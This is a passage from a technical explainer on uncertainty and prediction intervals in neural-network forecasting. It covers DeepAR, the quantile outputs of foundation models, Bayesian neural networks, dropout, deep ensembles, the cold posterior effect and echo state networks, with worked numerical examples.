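The methods so far give a distribution for one outcome. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, chain one-step distributions to forecast a whole sequence. Their network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a list of numbers $h_t$, the state, that summarises the series so far. At each step it updates the state from the previous value and any known inputs $x_t$, such as the day of the week, and then outputs the parameters $\theta$ of the next distribution:

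$$h_t = h(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H} \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{t=T+1}^{T+H} p\bigl(y_t \mid \theta(h_t)\bigr)$$

Training maximises this likelihood on past data, where every $y_{t-1}$ is known. To forecast, DeepAR generates 200 sample paths by feeding each simulated value back in as the next observation, as in Hyndman's lynx simulation. Unlike the lynx simulation, which draws every error from one fixed distribution, DeepAR recalculates the distribution at each step. On Amazon sales data, the spread of its forecasts rose in the fourth quarter and fell afterwards.

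Sample paths also account for the dependence between steps. Salinas and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the simulated values among the paths at each step, which left each week's distribution unchanged but removed the dependence between weeks. Calibration for nine-week totals got worse, and the pinball loss at the 0.9-quantile rose by 10%.

The developer still has to choose the family of distributions, and a wrong choice can make the forecasts much worse. Suppose a spare part sells 0.5 units a month on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution with these values gives a 31% chance of negative sales. A negative binomial distribution, which allows only whole numbers from zero up, gives a 71% chance of no sales and a 5% chance of three or more. Salinas and colleagues tested simpler versions of their network, one with each family, on monthly sales of car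 parts. The normal version's loss, averaged over several horizons and two quantiles, was 19% higher than that of the best earlier method, while the negative binomial version's was 1% lower. The two versions also scaled their inputs differently, so the choice of family may not explain the whole gap.

### What forecasting foundation models output

A time-series foundation model is a network trained once on a very large collection of series. It can then forecast a new series from its history without further training. Some, such as Timer-XL and IBM's TTM, return only point forecasts, according to Besher and colleagues. Most of the prominent ones now return quantiles.

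The first version of Chronos, which Amazon released in 2024, divided the range of values into bins, predicted the next bin with a softmax and generated sample paths. The first version of Moirai, from Salesforce, output a mixture of distributions. Later versions of both models output quantiles, as does Google's TimesFM-2.5.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 120 million weights that can forecast up to 1,024 steps at once. For each step, it returns a set of quantiles, including the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, which give a 98% interval. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) describes a smaller model that returns nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, so its widest interval is 80%. A user who needs a 95% interval from this model would have to guess the shape of the tails of the distribution.

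*Timestral* (2026), which introduces four models from the company Mistral, explains that developers moved away from sampling because generating many paths takes a lot of computing and errors can build up as the model feeds its own predictions back in. TiRex, Toto-2.0 and TimesFM-3 are instead trained with several consecutive blocks of data hidden, so that they learn to forecast further ahead directly. Timestral achieves the same result without hiding data, by giving the network separate placeholders for the values it has to forecast.

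In one set of results from GIFT-Eval, a collection of forecasting tests, the quantile forecasts of all three foundation models listed in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) had a lower quantile loss than those of every statistical and neural baseline. A low quantile loss does not guarantee good calibration, however. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas found calibration problems at long horizons in some accurate models (*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026).

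Separate quantiles for each step also leave out the dependence between steps. For the utility whose hourly demand forecasts have an error standard deviation of 10 megawatts, the 0.9-quantile for each hour is 12.8 megawatts above the forecast. Adding these margins over 24 hours gives 308 megawatt-hours, which is the right margin for the day's total only if the hourly errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, the right margin is 63 megawatt-hours.

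Another problem is that prediction intervals can be too narrow beyond the model's maximum horizon. Timestral and Toto-2.0 can forecast in blocks, using the predicted medians of one block as inputs for the next. Suppose the series is a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 10, and each block is four steps long. After eight steps, the true standard deviation is 28.3. If the model treats the median at step four as a real observation, its predicted standard deviation will be 20, as if only four steps had passed, and its 95% interval will contain about 83% of outcomes.

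### Are these intervals model-based?

A mean-and-variance network, a mixture density network and DeepAR are all stochastic models, because each specifies a distribution from which a forecaster can simulate outcomes. Prediction intervals taken from that distribution are therefore model-based. This answers Wikle's complaint that networks lack an error term, although the intervals can still be inaccurate if the chosen distribution family or the fit is poor.

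These networks still lack the parameter level of Wikle's hierarchical models, in which the parameters have their own distributions. Training produces one set of weights, and the predicted spread assumes those weights are correct. The three equally plausible networks from earlier forecast 90, 100 and 110, each with a noise standard deviation of 10. Any one of them alone would give a 95% interval of ±19.6, but including the disagreement between them widens it to about ±25.3. The variance output can't be relied on to supply the difference, because it is fitted to errors on the training data and is an extrapolation for any input unlike those in that data.

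The intervals from a quantile network are harder to call model-based, because a few quantiles don't determine a full distribution or a way to simulate a sequence. Many different models could therefore produce the same interval. Researchers often call quantile regression distribution-free because it assumes no error distribution, but it doesn't guarantee coverage without further adjustment.

Foundation models complicate this, because they can account for one kind of uncertainty that the other networks ignore. *Timestral* interprets their training as approximate Bayesian inference. If $f$ is the unknown process behind a series, the ideal forecast averages over all the processes that fit the observed history:

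$$p(y_{\text{future}} \mid y_{\text{past}}) = \int p(y_{\text{future}} \mid y_{\text{past}}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{\text{past}})\, df$$

A network trained on many series from different processes learns to approximate this average directly, or its quantiles if trained with the pinball loss. Suppose a developer generated thousands of artificial weather records, each with its own chance of rain, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a new record starts with three rainy days, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is an 80% chance of rain, which matches that of the cautious forecaster who started with no preference among the rain probabilities. The network would learn to give this forecast even though it has only one set of weights.

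The training data then serve as the prior, the distribution of processes that the forecaster considers plausible in advance. *Timestral* warns that a prior with too much random variation makes intervals too wide even for regular series, and one with too little makes them too narrow. Its developers first trained the models only on artificial series from generators they had designed, so the prior was explicit at that stage. They then added real series, whose underlying processes nobody knows, so a user can no longer write down the assumptions behind an interval.

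## What do random weights and ensembles add?

A network that outputs a distribution still makes each forecast with one set of trained weights, so its distribution leaves out uncertainty about the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over weights, and an ensemble uses several trained networks. In both cases, the predictive distribution also includes the disagreement between plausible networks.

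### The posterior over weights

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The forecast averages the predictive distributions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability:

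$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

This adds the parameter level that Wikle's hierarchical models have and ordinary networks lack.

Suppose a shop's sales follow $y = wx + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is last year's sales and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units. The shop considers three weights, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, equally plausible. It sold 100 units last year, so the forecasts from the three weights were 90, 100 and 110. This year it sells 105. If the errors are normal, the posterior probabilities of the weights are now 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42.

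As before, the variance of a new outcome is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. Here the noise variance is 100 for every weight. For an input of 100, the weighted variance of the forecasts 90, 100 and 110 is 51.

| Training data | New input | Noise variance | Variance of the means | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome of 105 at input 100 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 12.3 |
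| One outcome of 105 at input 100 | 300 | 100 | 456 | 23.6 |
| Ten outcomes at input 100, averaging 102 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 10.2 |

Weight uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the data and shrinks as data accumulate, while the noise stays the same.

A "95%" interval that included the spread of the means but not the noise would contain about 74% of outcomes after one observation and only 32% after ten, so the error from omitting the noise grows with more data.

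### Why nobody computes it exactly

The usual starting points for Bayesian neural networks are a 1992 paper by David MacKay and a 1996 book by Radford Neal. Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

The posterior is hard to compute because $p(D)$ requires adding up the likelihood over every possible set of weights. The shop example had only three sets, but Hyndman's small lynx network has 41 weights, and trying just ten values for each would mean $10^{41}$ combinations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping hidden units leaves the forecasts unchanged.

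**Markov chain Monte Carlo** avoids $p(D)$ by drawing samples from the posterior. The forecast is then the average over $S$ sampled networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The sampler proposes a move from the current weights to new ones and compares their posterior densities. In the simplest version, it always accepts a move to a higher density and accepts a move to half the density with 50% probability. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that such methods need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they don't require computing $p(D)$.

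Small random changes to the weights explore the possible values slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample, which is then accepted or rejected. Each step requires a gradient over the whole training set. Versions that need less computation use small random batches of the data and usually skip the accept-or-reject step, which makes the samples somewhat biased.

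**Variational inference** turns the problem into optimisation. The developer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior, by maximising

$$\mathrm{E}_q\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The expectation rewards fitting the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it penalises moving away from the prior. The common "mean-field" version gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, which doubles the number of constants to fit.

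Treating the weights as independent can make the forecast's variance too large or too small. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The best mean-field approximation gives each a variance of 0.19, so it gives a variance of 0.38 to a forecast equal to either their sum or their difference. The true variance is 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites a proof that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions even while it underestimates the variance of the weights.

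**The Laplace approximation** starts with a network trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty on large weights that serves as the prior. It fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, and the curvature of the training loss there determines the width. For a single weight with a curvature of 400, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. If the forecast changes by 100 for each unit of that weight, the weight contributes a standard deviation of 5 to the forecast. The method requires only one training run, but it describes only one peak of the posterior.

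### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, so that the same input gives a different output on each pass through the network. They also showed that dropout training can be interpreted as variational inference for a deep Gaussian process.

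After $T$ passes, the average output is the forecast, and the predictive variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \tau^{-1} + \text{sample variance of the } T \text{ outputs}$$

The term $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance, and users who look only at the spread of the passes leave it out. The original method calculates it from $\tau = p\,l^2/(2N\lambda)$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights, and $l$ is how smooth the forecaster expects the function to be. Doubling $l$ with everything else fixed divides the noise variance by four. The formula doesn't use the network's observed errors.

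The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout. On carbon dioxide levels from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, an ordinary network gave an absurd forecast for a point far beyond the training data. Repeated passes with dropout also gave an absurd forecast, but their large spread indicated high uncertainty.

That spread may not measure weight uncertainty. Suppose a forecast is the sum of 100 units that contribute 1 each, and dropout removes each unit with probability 5%. The output then has a standard deviation of 2.2, whether the network learned those contributions from a hundred examples or a million. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) make the general argument that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so dropout with an untuned rate looks more like an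 ensemble of networks that share weights.

### Trip forecasts at Uber

Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, combined dropout with a separate estimate of the noise. They forecast the number of completed trips one day ahead in eight North American cities, using three years of data for training, four months for validation and eight months for testing. Their network's encoder compressed the last 28 days into a short list of numbers, which a prediction network then combined with information such as holidays.

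For each forecast, they ran the network many times with a 5% dropout rate and computed the variance of the outputs, $\eta_1^2$. They estimated the noise variance $\eta_2^2$ as the average squared error on the validation data. The 95% interval was the forecast plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}$.

| Included in the interval | Average coverage | Range across cities |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network only | 78.2% | 71.9–85.9% |
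| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% | 80.2–95.8% |
| Dropout in both, plus the noise estimate | 95.2% | 90.5–99.2% |

Only the interval that included noise reached 95% coverage on average, and its coverage was still too low in Chicago and too high in Boston. Zhu and Laptev attribute the gain from dropout in the encoder to days that look unlike the training data. The coverage figures aren't enough to confirm this, because dropout in more layers also adds random variation to the forecasts for ordinary days.

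The sum also counts some uncertainty twice. Validation errors already include the error in the trained weights, so $\eta_2^2$ tends to overestimate the noise, as Zhu and Laptev acknowledge. Using $\eta_2$ alone would give the held-out-error interval described earlier, which has the same width every day. The dropout term lets the width vary. That term was largest on New Year's Eve, which Uber already knew was the hardest day to predict.

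Uber used such intervals to detect faults in its services and raised an alarm when a measurement fell outside them. In a test on 100 metrics, 17 of which had real anomalies, the system caught all 17 and raised four false alarms.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler way to get several plausible networks, which is to train several. Their deep ensemble works as follows:

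1. Give each network two outputs, a mean and a variance, and train it with the Gaussian loss that Nix and Weigend used.
2. Train five such networks on the full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples.
3. Average the five predictive distributions. For a simple interval, replace the average with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

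"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" suggests optionally training the networks on slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss. In its experiments, giving each network its own bootstrap sample made results worse, since such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Suppose the five networks forecast 95, 98, 100, 103 and 104, with noise standard deviations of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The average noise variance is 102 and the variance of the means is 10.8, so the total standard deviation is 10.6 and the 95% interval is 100 ± 20.8. The spread of the means alone would give ±6.4. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found, on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise, that networks trained with squared error, with their spread taken as the uncertainty, did worse than networks that learned a variance.

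An ensemble's spread comes from randomness in training, the procedural variability that Huang and colleagues describe. This spread doesn't always match the uncertainty about the weights. For example, the courier firm's one-constant "network" has zero spread across training runs, but with 100 deliveries and a nearly flat prior, the posterior for the average has a standard deviation of about one minute. Deep ensembles work because large networks have many good solutions and different training runs reach different ones.

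Some methods add more randomness to make the ensemble members differ. Mancini, Calvo-Pardo and Olmo (2021), in *Extremely Randomized Neural Networks for Constructing Prediction Intervals*, remove a random set of units from each member before training and leave them out throughout. Each member therefore has its own structure and its own fully trained weights, whereas in ordinary dropout each reduced network typically gets a single training step and shares its weights with the others.

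In their simulations, dropout, the bootstrap and the randomised networks all gave roughly correct coverage for 95% and 99% intervals, and the randomised networks did best for 90% intervals. Dropout intervals were correct only for particular dropout rates, whereas the randomised networks worked across a range of rates. *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* (Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo, 2021), an earlier version of the work, stresses that any valid interval from dropout must also include the noise in the data. Intervals from ensembles of reservoir networks must include it too.

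Mancini and colleagues also split the forecast error into noise, estimation error and bias, where bias is the gap between the true function and the best one the network can represent. If all the ensemble members share the same bias, it shifts their forecasts equally, so the spread of those forecasts doesn't measure it.

### How close do the approximations come?

To judge an approximation to the posterior, we need to know what the posterior looks like. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the full training data with 512 of Google's specialised processors. For a 20-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data and produced 720 sampled networks.

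They then compared these samples with methods that need less computation. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same category. Total variation is the average gap between their probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The HMC row compares one run with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
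| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best small-batch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

On five small numerical datasets, with networks that output a mean and a standard deviation, HMC usually beat the alternatives on both point forecasts and likelihood. But even HMC may not have found the whole posterior, because separate runs settled in different regions for some weights, although their predictions were mostly similar.

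A closer match to the posterior does not guarantee better calibration. On CIFAR-10, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was underconfident, and the deep ensemble and the variational method had the best-calibrated probabilities. HMC also did surprisingly badly on corrupted images.

These results complicate the argument over whether ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model is right and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is right. Izmailov and colleagues reply that deep ensembles come closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference, an accepted Bayesian method. Sommer and Rügamer object in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) that an ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases.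 The courier firm's ensemble, which has no spread at all, illustrates their point. Ensembles resemble the posterior on CIFAR-10, but they may not do so for a sales forecast.

### Sharpened posteriors and doubtful priors

The posterior itself may be a poor target. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised it to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

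This temperature $T$ changes the distribution of the weights, unlike temperature scaling, which changes the output probabilities. Setting $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower $T$ gives a sharper, "cold" posterior. With $T = 0.1$, each observation counts ten times. For the shop, this would almost rule out the weight 0.9 after a single year and cut the variance of the means from 51 to 25.

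In theory, $T = 1$ should be best if the model and prior are right. Wenzel and colleagues found that sampled networks at $T = 1$ predicted worse than one ordinary network, both on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews, but better than it at lower temperatures. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly below $T = 0.1$, and the advantage persisted down to $T = 0.0001$. They also found that many earlier Bayesian papers had used temperatures below 1, in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

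Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Inaccurate sampling.** Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with HMC on small networks and found close agreement, so they considered this unlikely.
- **Altered training data.** Developers often add flipped and cropped copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect disappeared without these copies, which arguably justify counting each image more than once.
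- **A wrong likelihood.** People select and clean the images in standard datasets, so the labels contain less noise than the model assumes.
- **A poor prior.** Wenzel and colleagues suspected this one, and found that the effect grew with the size of the network.

Altered images can't explain the effect on the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues saw it there without using altered copies. With the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood. The two studies used different samplers and priors with different variances (1 and 1/40, respectively), and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

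Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of cooling depends on the approximation. They tested seven methods with four families of priors on three image datasets, without using any altered images. Cooling clearly helped mean-field variational inference, but made little difference to ensembles trained to keep their members' weights apart. They tuned each method for accuracy, which may have favoured settings with worse uncertainty estimates. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, so anyone forecasting numerical outcomes would have to find the best temperature by testing on held-out data.

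The prior is also hard to choose, because nobody has beliefs about the value of an individual weight. The usual choice, an independent normal distribution for each weight, is made for convenience. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from this prior, a typical network assigned most of its probability to the same few categories for every image. Nobody would expect that before seeing the data, and changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect.

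Izmailov and colleagues argue that the relevant prior is the one over functions, which depends mainly on the network's structure. With three differently shaped priors over the weights, accuracy on film reviews ranged only from 86.3% to 86.9%. Cheng and colleagues also found that the family of priors made little difference, although they cite a 2022 study in which heavy-tailed priors helped when sampling was more careful.

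Similar results under several priors don't show that any of the priors is reasonable, since they could all share the same fault. A Bayesian network's interval is model-based in Wikle's full sense, but its stated 95% probability follows from the prior and the likelihood, and can be checked only by comparing such intervals with actual outcomes.

### Can Bayesian networks now scale?

In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks, apparently not counting dropout systems like Uber's. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling, long the approach that needed the most computation, is now practical for networks with millions of weights. The main change is to train the network in the ordinary way first and start sampling from the result, so that the sampler doesn't spend time in improbable regions. Sampling then takes roughly as long as the training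 did.

On a small dataset of aircraft wing noise, one such run gave predictive distributions about as good as those of an ensemble of 35 networks. They also collect results for larger models:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
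| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The language model got slightly worse at predicting English but better at recognising unfamiliar text. Sommer and Rügamer selected these comparisons to support their case. They come from different papers with different baselines, and none involves time series forecasting.

Most of the computation now goes into prediction, because every sampled network has to process every new input. A forecast can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network. Storing 1,000 copies of the ResNet-18 would take about 45 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer therefore want researchers to work on compressing many samples into a few. They also concede that nobody can be sure a sampler has converged when the network is this large.

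Variational methods have scaled up too. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a new variational method to large image networks and to networks designed for time-series forecasting. Variational methods still only approximate the posterior, however much computing power is available, whereas a sampler in theory gets closer to it the longer it runs.

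### Can noise and ignorance be separated?

The variance formula splits the total variance into noise and weight uncertainty. A forecaster could use a reliable split to judge whether more data could narrow the interval, but several recent papers cast doubt on the split's reliability.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that bias leads to overestimates of noise and underestimates of ignorance. Suppose every network in an ensemble makes the seasonal error from earlier, with forecasts 10 units too high in winter and 10 too low in summer, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The networks agree, so their spread is close to zero. The variance output learns the average squared error, $25 + 100 = 125$, all of which counts as noise, so the forecaster would wrongly conclude that the forecasts cannot be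 improved.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that each method captures only part of the remaining uncertainty. For example, a deep ensemble trained on one dataset varies the training run but not the sample of data.

Estimates of noise and ignorance also overlap in practice. *Position* (2025), the paper on language-model agents, describes tests on a deep ensemble of image classifiers. The two estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which should depend on ignorance, and at predicting disagreement between human labellers, which should depend on noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a 2024 benchmark in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, meaning they ordered the images very similarly.

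Larger networks may make this harder. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the estimated ignorance vanishes as networks grow, so the total uncertainty mostly reflects the noise estimate.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong, because difficult inputs may be both noisy and rare. Testing the estimates requires data for which the right answer is known. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 partly artificial datasets with known posteriors for this purpose.

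Splitting the uncertainty imperfectly into components harms a prediction interval less than leaving one out, because the interval's width depends only on the total uncertainty. The split matters when someone has to choose between gathering more data, changing the network and accepting the uncertainty.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training separate parts of a network to estimate the two uncertainties, one on prediction errors and the other on persistent ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five datasets without worsening predictions. But most forecasters have no comparable record of the noise to train on, because next month's sales happen only once, whereas several people can label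 the same image.

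## What happens when a network is placed inside a statistical model?

A Bayesian neural network takes a lot of computing because it gives every weight a distribution. Wikle proposed a combination that takes less, in which a network transforms the inputs and a statistical model with error terms connects the result to the data. Only the statistical part needs distributions. The examples use echo state networks, because training never changes their inner weights.

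### A network with random inner weights

McDermott and Wikle (2017), in *An Ensemble Quadratic Echo State Network for Nonlinear Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, extended the basic echo state network with earlier inputs, squared states and an error term:

$$h_t = g\!\left(\frac{\nu}{|\lambda_W|}\,W h_{t-1} + U \tilde{x}_t\right), \qquad z_t = V_1 h_t + V_2 h_t^2 + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's state, $\tilde{x}_t$ contains the current input and several earlier ones, $g$ maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and $h_t^2$ is the state with every entry squared. In these applications, each entry of the fixed random matrices $W$ and $U$ was zero with 90% probability and otherwise a random number between −0.1 and 0.1.

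The factor in front of $W$ controls how quickly the network forgets old inputs. Dividing by $|\lambda_W|$, the size of the largest eigenvalue of $W$, puts all such networks on a common scale, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, then sets the rate of forgetting. In a network with a single unit, an input's influence is multiplied by at most $\nu$ at each step. After three steps, at most about 4% of the influence is left with $\nu = 0.35$, and up to about 86% with $\nu = 0.95$.

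Estimating $V_1$ and $V_2$ is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression. If $H$ collects the states and their squares over the training period and $Z$ the outcomes, the solution is

$$\hat V = Z H^{\top}\bigl(H H^{\top} + r I\bigr)^{-1}$$

where $r$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula replaces the long optimisation that other networks need. An R program took under 15 seconds on a laptop to train an ensemble and produce its forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures. A hierarchical statistical model took over an hour to generate the same number of samples.

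### Redrawing the random weights

A different draw of $W$ and $U$ gives a different forecast, and the ensemble version uses this to obtain an interval:

1. Draw new random matrices $W$ and $U$.
2. Run the training inputs through the network to get the states.
3. Fit the output weights by ridge regression.
4. Forecast the test period.
5. Repeat, 500 times in this study, and take the middle 95% of the forecasts.

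The spread of the forecasts across draws is smaller when the network has very many units. McDermott and Wikle preferred small networks, with 60 and 120 units in their two applications, partly because they expected these to give more realistic uncertainty. But they chose the size by squared error on a validation period, so the procedure does not ensure that the intervals have the right width.

In a simulation, the ensemble's 95% intervals were about the right width, containing 95.4% of the true values. The data came from the Lorenz-96 system, a toy model of the atmosphere, here with 40 locations around a circle, each affecting its neighbours. After training on 651 time steps, the ensemble forecast the last 99, each from six steps earlier.

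The main test was the 2015–16 El Niño and the La Niña that followed it, the warm and cold phases of an irregular cycle in the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. The ensemble forecast the average temperature of a standard region six months ahead, for every second month of the two years. It underestimated the December 2015 peak, as almost every other model did, but its intervals contained all 12 outcomes. Intervals that truly covered only 90% of outcomes would still contain all 12 about 28% of the time. The stated training period runs to September 2015, later than four of the 12 forecast dates, so either that date is a misprint or those four were not true forecasts.

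Wikle also reports a later case in which the ensemble, using data up to June 2017, forecast the La Niña of December 2017, while the official outlook gave La Niña a probability of only about 15%. This is only one event, and the forecast was published after the outcome was known. Events with a 15% probability should happen about one time in seven, so the official outlook may have been well calibrated.

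### Error terms and priors at the output

*Deep Echo State Networks with Uncertainty Quantification for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (McDermott and Wikle, 2018) stacks several echo state networks. The deepest layer receives the inputs. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, shortens that layer's state, and the compressed state becomes the input to the layer above. The final regression uses the states of all the layers, so slow and fast changes can both affect the forecast.

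The data were maps, which also had to be compressed. Each map $z_t$ is approximately a weighted sum of a few fixed spatial patterns, $z_t \approx \Phi\alpha_t$, where $\Phi$ holds the patterns and $\alpha_t$ their weights in month $t$. The network forecasts only the weights $\alpha_t$.

McDermott and Wikle acknowledge that the ensemble ignores the detail lost in this compression, as well as the estimation error in the output weights and in the residual variance. Their Bayesian version adds all three. If $h_t^{(j)}$ holds the states of every layer for the $j$-th random draw, then

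$$z_t \sim N(\Phi\alpha_t,\ \Sigma_z), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} B^{(j)} h_t^{(j)} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\ \sigma_\eta^2 I)$$

The covariance $\Sigma_z$ describes the lost detail and any measurement error, $\eta_t$ is the error in forecasting the pattern weights, and the matrices $B^{(j)}$ are the output weights. The random networks run once, and their states are then fixed inputs to a Bayesian regression with $J = 100$ draws.

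This regression has far more weights than data. For a two-layer network, the ranges searched imply between 3,100 and 9,500 candidate inputs for each pattern, but soil moisture has fewer than 770 months of training data. The prior therefore pushes most weights close to zero. Each weight comes from a wide normal distribution (variance 5) with 25% probability, and otherwise from a narrow one (variance 0.001). A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler draws 5,000 sets of weights and variances and discards the first 1,000.

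| Source of uncertainty | Ensemble | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
| Random inner weights | included, by redrawing | 100 fixed draws, combined in one regression |
| Output weights | left out | included |
| Error in the pattern weights | in the equation, but no forecasting step draws it | included |
| Detail lost in compression | left out | included, with a covariance fixed in advance |
| Settings such as size and memory | left out | left out |

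### Soil moisture six months ahead

Farmers in the US corn belt plant in May, so a forecast of May soil moisture made in November could help them plan. McDermott and Wikle used Pacific sea temperatures as the input because El Niño and La Niña affect rainfall in North America. They trained the models on monthly data from January 1948 to November 2011 and tested them on each May from 2012 to 2017.

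| Model | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer ensemble | 3507.84 | 239.16 |
| One layer, Bayesian | 3463.28 | 196.59 |
| Two-layer ensemble | 3303.64 | 229.96 |
| Two layers, Bayesian | 3296.39 | 190.45 |
| Three-layer ensemble | 3307.51 | 224.68 |
| Three layers, Bayesian | 3299.04 | 189.80 |
| Linear statistical model | 3509.63 | 198.09 |
| Long-term average | 3642.54 | not given |

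The two-layer ensemble and its Bayesian version have almost the same squared error, but the Bayesian version's CRPS is 17% lower. The errors are similar partly because McDermott and Wikle set the priors so that both versions fitted the training data about equally well. Most of the difference in CRPS must therefore come from the stated uncertainty.

The linear model forecasts each month's pattern weights as a linear function of earlier ones, plus an error term whose covariance comes from the model's own residuals. Its squared error was the highest of any model except the long-term average, yet its CRPS was better than that of every non-Bayesian network. Compared with the two-layer ensemble, it was the worse choice for a point forecast but the better choice for an interval.

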